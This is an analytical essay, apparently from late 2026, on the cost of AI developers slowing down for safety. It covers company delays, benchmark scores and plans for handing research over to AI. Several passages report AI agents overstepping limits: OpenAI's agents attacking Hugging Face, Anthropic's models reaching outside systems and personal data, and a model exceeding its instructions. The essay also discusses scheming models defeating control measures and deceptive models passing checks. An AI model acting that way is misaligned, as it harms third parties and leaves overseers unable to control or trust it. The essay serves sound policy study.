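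Anthropic warned investors that its models might improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak. Since late 2025 it has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026, and it must pay whether or not it is training models. A company with such commitments saves little by postponing a training run, so how much it loses by waiting depends on how useful the chips are for other work.

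### Who moved ahead

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into its index. It updated the index slightly between late October and mid-November, and most of the leading models arrived in between:

| Model | Late October | Mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not yet released | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not yet released | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Not yet released | 61 |
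| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Not yet released | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 57 |

The late-October scores come from Tom's Hardware. Most of the later ones come from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), and those for Neon and Opus 5.5 come from Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model*. Carbon and Opus 5.5 each scored one point higher in the later edition, though neither model had changed. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Neon is also one point.

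OpenAI lost ground while GPT-6.1 Astra remained unreleased. By late October, Google and Anthropic had both passed OpenAI's best model on this index, and Carbon's listed price was also lower. Three weeks later, OpenAI was back in second place. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost, though Mynavi News notes that Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which it switched to a substitute model.

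Neon's win over Opus 5.5 is weak evidence that caution set Anthropic back. Google released Neon two months after Opus 5.5, and it led by only two points. On another combined measure, the Vals Index, the two models scored 70.9% and 70.1%, and Opus 5.5 did better on two tests, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Artificial Analysis calls Neon's gain over Carbon small. Anthropic was also selling a stronger model, Fable 5.2, which was four points ahead of Neon.

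Neon may still be better than its scores. In his Thanksgiving post, Mowshowitz collects users' reactions, including one user's claim that Neon solved problems no other model could, even Fable 5.2. He finds the feedback remarkably positive, although Google employees were promoting most of it. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* also puts the model first on Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents. If coding agents are what speeds up AI research, this result should worry rivals more than the general ranking.

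Spending followed a different pattern from test scores. Vercel, a platform for building software, reported that open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received almost two-thirds of the money spent there, according to Yeni Şafak. Customers were moving much of their work to cheap models while still paying Anthropic for the rest. The figures come from one platform and predate the autumn delays, but they don't suggest that withholding Mythos had driven customers away.

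Cases of one company slowing down because another did are hard to find. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's suspended tests each followed the company's own incidents. Amodei believes that companies do copy one another's safety practices, especially when recruits mention them as a reason for choosing Anthropic, and that a company can still influence others this way when it isn't in front, though less powerfully.

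The closest thing to a response came on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, and asked every leading developer to promise not to build one if doing so meant losing control. Tech Trenches points out that their statement contains no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since the start of October. Based on past releases, 9to5Google had expected the first in November or December, so Google may have hurried a little. But it was already training Gemini 4 in July, before either of OpenAI's pauses.

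### Control, misuse and theft

The longest delay, four months for Mythos, was a precaution against people misusing the model. Anthropic would have needed the same precaution with a model it fully trusted, so the delay doesn't show how much control slows a developer down. Rivals sometimes delay general release for this reason too. Google offered Carbon to cyber defenders before other customers, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

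OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's suspended tests are much better evidence about control, because the danger came from the models' own actions inside the companies. They also affected a different kind of lead, because OpenAI's pauses stopped some of the research. A two-week pause of that kind could set a company's technology back further than four months without a public release would.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is an intermediate case. A company can let its own staff use a model that exceeds its instructions if it monitors every action and keeps the model in a sandbox, but it can't count on millions of customers to take the same precautions. Control may therefore keep a model useful for research after the company has given up selling it, and a developer that relies on control could fall behind in sales without losing its technical lead.

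The postponement of pretraining mainly concerns theft and alignment. Some of the same work also helps with control, because an isolated computing cluster that protects against theft can also stop an agent from escaping. Only part of the six weeks should therefore count toward control.

Pauses such as OpenAI's are hard to classify even when control is the only reason for them. OpenAI stopped because its control measures were too weak for the models it was running. If it had built the new environments before July, it would have spent the money sooner and might have avoided the pause. Part of the two weeks therefore counts as a loss from having too little control.

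### What accidents cost

The agents' attack on Hugging Face led to OpenAI's own investigation and the August pause. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry into OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The computing OpenAI used for its investigation was probably the smallest of these burdens.

Anthropic's prospectus describes incidents in which four of its models reached outside systems during safety tests. In one, a model accessed an individual's personal data. Anthropic informed everyone affected, suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused the riskier environments it used for reinforcement learning. As with OpenAI, the main drawback was interrupted work.

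Lawsuits could make future accidents more expensive. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, and that its insurance might be inadequate. It also warned that as models help to build their successors, errors could pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect or repair. A developer that found such a flaw late might have to retrain several models. No company has reported a loss of that kind, but it could easily exceed the cost of the checks that would have prevented it.

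Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, goes further and argues that safety is the product. In his view, OpenAI has to stop and fix its agents because it won't last long as a company if it sells something unreliable. This is a good argument about faults that customers notice. Customers whose files are deleted by an agent may well switch to a more careful supplier. But the argument doesn't cover a model that quietly weakens its developer's safety research, since customers would never see the damage and might even prefer the product that came out sooner.

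Accidents narrow the gap in lost progress between a careful leader and a careless rival, and the size of the effect depends on how often they happen and how long work stops afterwards. Suppose control slows the leader by one month a year, while the rival's lighter measures slow it by a quarter of a month. Suppose also that the rival has a 50% chance each year of a serious accident that the leader would avoid.

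| Rival's response to an accident | Rival's expected loss from accidents | Leader's net overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | None | 0.75 months a year |
| Stops for two weeks | About 0.25 months | About 0.5 months a year |
| Stops for a month | 0.5 months | 0.25 months a year |
| Stops for six weeks | About 0.7 months | Almost nothing |

In this example the leader's gross overhead is always one month. Its net overhead varies from three-quarters of a month to almost nothing, depending mostly on what the rival does after an accident.

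The incidents of 2026 can't show how much more likely accidents are without control. OpenAI and Anthropic both used extensive safeguards and still had accidents. They may have reported more than other companies because they had very capable agents, looked harder or were more willing to publish what they found. If careful developers have nearly as many accidents as careless ones, the rows with long stops are too favourable to the leader, because it would also lose much of that time.

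### A rival under less scrutiny

OpenAI and Anthropic both lost the most from work they chose to stop after their accidents. A rival could instead keep working and repair only the immediate damage, which would put it in the first row of the table. Its agents might then cause further accidents, but it could overtake the leader before that happened.

Outsiders can sometimes force a developer to acknowledge an accident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter private. But if an agent sabotages an experiment inside a company, nobody outside will ask questions, and the company might not find out itself if its monitoring is poor.

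A company's exposure also depends on its business. Anthropic earns substantially all of its revenue from AI, as Yeni Şafak notes, while Google and Meta have large advertising businesses that could cover a loss. The same scandal would therefore threaten Anthropic more than Google. A company that publishes its model's weights is also less exposed, since many of the accidents will happen on the computers of people who download it. Chinese developers are less exposed to American lawsuits and Senate inquiries, though they answer to their own government.

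Some scrutiny falls on every company, however careful. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports an industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. Axios found that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. An investigation doesn't reduce net overhead if it takes up as much of a careful company's time as a careless one's.

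Accidents therefore probably make net overhead smaller than gross overhead between large American companies, which have customers, regulators and journalists watching them. A leader shouldn't count on the same reduction against a rival that can hide its accidents or doesn't care about them.

### Other reasons for the delays

If a company would have waited anyway, its delay doesn't show how much it gave up for safety. Tech Trenches makes the fullest case for doubting Anthropic's postponement. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, including Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down and Fable 5.2 ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

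The announcement's timing also attracted suspicion. Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised about $81 billion, and Amodei's essay followed 11 days later. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Tech Trenches concedes that the essay may not explain the rise, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. It also believes that Anthropic did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

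Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors as a risk more than a month before presenting it to the public as a step towards legislation, which seems to rule out the idea that the delay was invented. The prospectus is weaker evidence of how long the delay will last, and the only reason it gives is protecting weights and intellectual property. The six weeks, the January date and the work on alignment come from Amodei's essay.

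Mowshowitz suspects that the prospectus is biased in the opposite direction. He thinks Anthropic used it to play down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and to tell investors that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. In Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

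A shortage of computing capacity may also explain a January start. Anthropic is renting capacity from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available, which it expects in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A large pretraining run might have had to wait for those chips. Anthropic had enough money, since Mowshowitz counts about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. There is no direct evidence that the run was meant for the new capacity, but if it was, Anthropic improved its security during weeks it would have lost anyway, and the safety work shortened its lead by much less than six weeks.

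Ordinary product planning could explain part of OpenAI's delay too. The company released a better and much cheaper Astra only weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out, so it may have given up little by skipping a version. Publicity is a less likely motive, because the news came from a newspaper and described a failed safety test, and rivals took the lead in the meantime.

Anthropic could settle most of the doubts about its delay by letting an independent evaluator see when it had planned to start the run and how it used its chips instead. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. That period probably includes the decision to postpone, which Anthropic described on 26 October as recent, but not the weeks of the delay.

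## How much of a lead researchers would spend on safety

The slowdowns of 2026 lasted from a couple of weeks to about four months. Researchers who plan for much more capable AI disagree about whether a developer would need a few months or many years for safety work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, once asked an audience of roughly 100 people how many months ahead they expected a company to be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to develop more safely. The typical answer was a three-month lead, of which the company would give up a third, according to the Hungarian news site Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). A show of hands in one room is weak evidence, but about 40% of the audience worked at leading AI companies, which would have to make that decision.

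### Greenblatt's five plans

The AI control researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five plans that need less and less political will:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety research and slow, controlled progress |
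| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Making AI trustworthy enough to take over the work quickly |
| D | A small team inside a company | No agreed delay, and limited computing | Getting safety research out of the models and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Building political will |

Greenblatt personally estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. We can't use these estimates to work out how much each extra month would reduce that risk, because the plans differ in much more than time. For example, governments would cooperate under Plan A instead of racing.

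Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, even though Plan A is by far the safest, after weighing how likely each plan is against how much risk would remain under it. This makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

### A company that spends its own lead

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen later worked out Plan C in more detail in a roadmap for the AI Futures Project, which they describe as a very rough draft. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises it. The roadmap assumes that the leading company is willing to slow down for several months and that a rival would overtake it within 1 to 12 months. The company then goes through four phases:

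1. It prepares until AI speeds up the labour in AI research about threefold.
2. It uses control to get safety research out of models that might be scheming, while it continues to build more capable ones.
3. It pauses once its models are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, and spends most of its lead making them trustworthy.
4. It hands the work over. The AIs then develop their own successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions.

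The company shouldn't spend its whole lead on the pause, because after the handoff the AIs also need time to make their successors safe before a careless rival catches up.

Control shortens the lead before the pause starts. Suppose a company is six months ahead and would need 18 months at full speed to reach the third phase. If control slows its research by 10%, it needs 20 months, and its lead falls to four months. If it then keeps one month in reserve, it can pause for three months. If control slows its research by 25%, it needs 24 months and has no lead left. The company would have more time if its rival also slowed down for safety.

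Greenblatt and Larsen also expect control to stop working at some level of capability, because the models can defeat it or because its overhead becomes too large for the useful work it allows. If models reach that level before they are capable enough for a handoff, the company has to choose between pausing early, with less capable assistants, and continuing with control it can't rely on. The roadmap leans towards continuing, despite some risk of losing control early on, in order to have more time to make the handoff safe.

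The roadmap is a plan for doing as well as possible in a bad situation. It calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome", because a few months is too little time to provide much assurance. It also predicts that real companies will act much less reasonably than this plan.

Many people reject the idea of handing control to AIs. thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* reports that Jan Leike disavows it, and that Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control with the help of AI monitors. Barak's approach would require a cap on the rate of progress, which he doesn't know how to set. thezvi finds none of the alternatives to a handoff convincing either, except not building superintelligence.

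A company that never handed over would need human checks permanently, so its control overhead could keep growing as AI became faster.

### Spending the lead late

The roadmap recommends that a company with a lead stay ahead at first and slow down later, because more capable models can do more safety research in each month of delay. By then, researchers can also study the dangerous models directly instead of guessing what they will be like.

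A company may have to race to build the lead it plans to use for safety research. Suppose it could reach the pause in 24 months with a one-month lead, or in 18 months with a four-month lead if it races. Racing adds three months to the pause but removes six months of earlier preparation. If AI triples the speed of safety research during the pause, the three extra months are worth nine months of unaided work, which is more than the six lost. If AI only doubles the speed, they are worth six months, so the company gains nothing by racing.

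Racing also speeds up the rival. In the example, the rival reaches the same level after 22 months instead of 25, so governments and everyone else have three months less to prepare. If the rival ends up only two months behind, the company gains only one month for the pause and the rival arrives five months sooner. This could easily happen, since Amodei himself says that being ahead "accelerates the field".

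Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Anthropic's strategy of leading in order to set an example. Other companies copy its safety practices but also race harder towards superintelligence. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate, and because Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place.

A company also gains only so much by waiting until its models are better. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the bottleneck around the time of the pause. Smarter AIs wouldn't produce more usable research after that, because the company would have to hold them back until people had checked their work. This is a good reason to pause then instead of continuing to a higher level of capability.

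The roadmap makes exceptions for companies in other situations. A company with an unusually large lead could pause earlier and still have time to pause again. If Chinese progress came mostly from leaked American models and algorithms, American companies could slow down early and lose almost none of their lead, because China would slow down too. They could then match the pace China would manage on its own.

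A more drastic option is for the leading developer to stop making its models more capable, let a competitor overtake it, and put all its resources into safety research for the new frontrunner to use. This would also show governments and competitors that the danger was serious. Greenblatt and Larsen think company leaders are very unlikely to accept this option, and the new frontrunner might not use the research properly. But they warn that a company could find this objection about the research convincing because it is convenient.

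### A plan that takes a decade

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how the world could carry out Plan A. Its authors include Greenblatt, Larsen and Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project says it would have arrived in 2030 without the two governments' intervention.

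Under the plan, companies publish how they train their models, and dozens of them catch up with the front-runners. Nobody uses a lead for safety work, because the plan deliberately lets leads disappear. If the deal between the two countries broke down, an even faster race could follow, since both would have many more chips by then. The plan therefore gives each country a way to destroy the computing power that the other has built since the deal.

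Kokotajlo explains the reasoning in an interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His plan for making AI safe starts with control, with independently trained AIs monitoring one another. Developers then build honest AIs at the level of the best human experts, using better training and tools for understanding models, and have huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment. No developer loses the race by adopting these measures, because the deal slows everyone. Verifying compliance would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

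He thinks three months would be far too short for this work, which would probably take more than a year. Misaligned models might hide their intentions until it was too late, so developers can't simply fix each failure as it appears. Developers might also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design.

Using fast AIs as researchers weakens this argument somewhat. If they think 100 times as fast as people, three months gives each of them 25 years of thinking time. But developers can use that time fully only if they already trust the AIs, and the work is supposed to establish that trust. Kokotajlo expects a solution to take a few years even with a billion trustworthy AIs working at that speed. He doubts that people could find one in a decade without them.

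He still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A. The interview gives a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), a company blog post, gives the forecast's estimate as 3–15%. It puts the chance of Plan D, the most likely path, at 25–50%. On either estimate of Plan A, a company would be unwise to count on an international deal.

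### Amodei's case for careful choices and domestic rules

Amodei is more optimistic. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and argues that people can make the risks very small "with the right choices." He thinks the danger of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-built AI can also help defend against AI that others build carelessly.

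Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that, besides the waiting period, his proposed law would let the government block unsafe models and require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing.

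Such a law would remove much of the pressure between American companies, but not the pressure from China. Amodei believes American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If China didn't slow down, American companies could spend that whole lead on safety and gain at most a year. Domestic rules would be enough only if the remaining safety work fit into that time or China slowed down too.

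In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them. Since the work would take much longer than the American lead, he concludes that very low risk probably requires an international agreement.

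Lifland acknowledges that Amodei never explicitly says domestic rules would be enough, and that this is his own inference from how rarely the essay mentions other countries. Amodei did include coordination with China in the three-step plan he published in September. They disagree more clearly about what to do first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate during the pause. If China insists on racing, he would restart American research but keep it as slow as possible without losing to China.

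Lifland supports Amodei's waiting period but wants a longer one. His group's model gives these median delays:

| Wait before a new model can help develop its successors | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes by law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

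The longer delays assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, assumptions Lifland calls generous. All the estimates are very uncertain. If they are right, a company with a three-month lead could observe the 14-day wait throughout the acceleration without losing its lead, but a 60–90 day wait would use up the lead if its rivals didn't have to wait too.

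Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining "very substantial" in such a close race. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If he is roughly right, Anthropic gave up a few days of its lead for six weeks to work on security and alignment, which is a very good trade for the company but does little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI.

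### Whether the United States could slow down alone

ChinaTalk considers the narrower question of whether China would move ahead if the United States slowed down. It concludes that the United States could probably slow down and stay ahead, though many people assume China would keep going at about the same speed and eventually take the lead. This conclusion strengthens the case for American rules even without a deal with China.

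Such a slowdown would limit the computing power companies use for research, or their use of AI to automate it. ChinaTalk expects this to use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because it thinks China would be 13 or 14 months behind without American advances to follow.

The conclusion depends on China remaining short of chips and continuing to rely on American advances. It could fail if Chinese companies obtained many more chips or stole the models that American companies were holding back. The conclusion also depends on the size of the slowdown. By the earlier conversion, cutting American computing by three-quarters would use up almost all of the usual lead, and the loss could be larger once AI does most of the research.

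The AI Futures Project also expects a US slowdown to slow China. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

ChinaTalk and Lifland could both be right. If China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the United States could use that year for safety work without an agreement. A year is much more than the month Kokotajlo's audience expected a company to give up. It reaches the lower end of Greenblatt's Plan B but is far short of the decade in Plan A.

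All of this assumes that the leading American developers slow down together, so a company that stopped alone couldn't count on the same protection.

### Forecasts to watch

Most of these claims are judgements about events that have never happened, but some will be tested in time. ChinaTalk's estimate of how much China gains from American advances is one of the easiest to check. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's new defences against distillation hold, the gap between American and Chinese models should grow well beyond seven months. If it doesn't, either the defences are letting some distillation through or distillation mattered less than ChinaTalk estimates.

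Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If progress is much slower, companies and governments will have more time to prepare, though aligning superintelligence could still be just as hard. Lifland's estimates of delay are harder to test, because nobody will see how fast the same companies would have moved without a waiting period.

Some evidence about rivals should soon appear as well. Amodei expects companies to copy good safety practices, so his view would gain support if OpenAI or Google adopted a waiting period like Anthropic's before any law required it. *AI 2040* predicts that whoever wins the race won't slow down alone to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A leading company could prove that wrong by giving up several months of research while a competitor was close behind.

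How much safety work is needed is the hardest of these judgements to check, and it accounts for much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland. A failure during a pause would show that the work wasn't finished, but an absence of failures would be weaker evidence that it was, because a deceptive model would also behave well.
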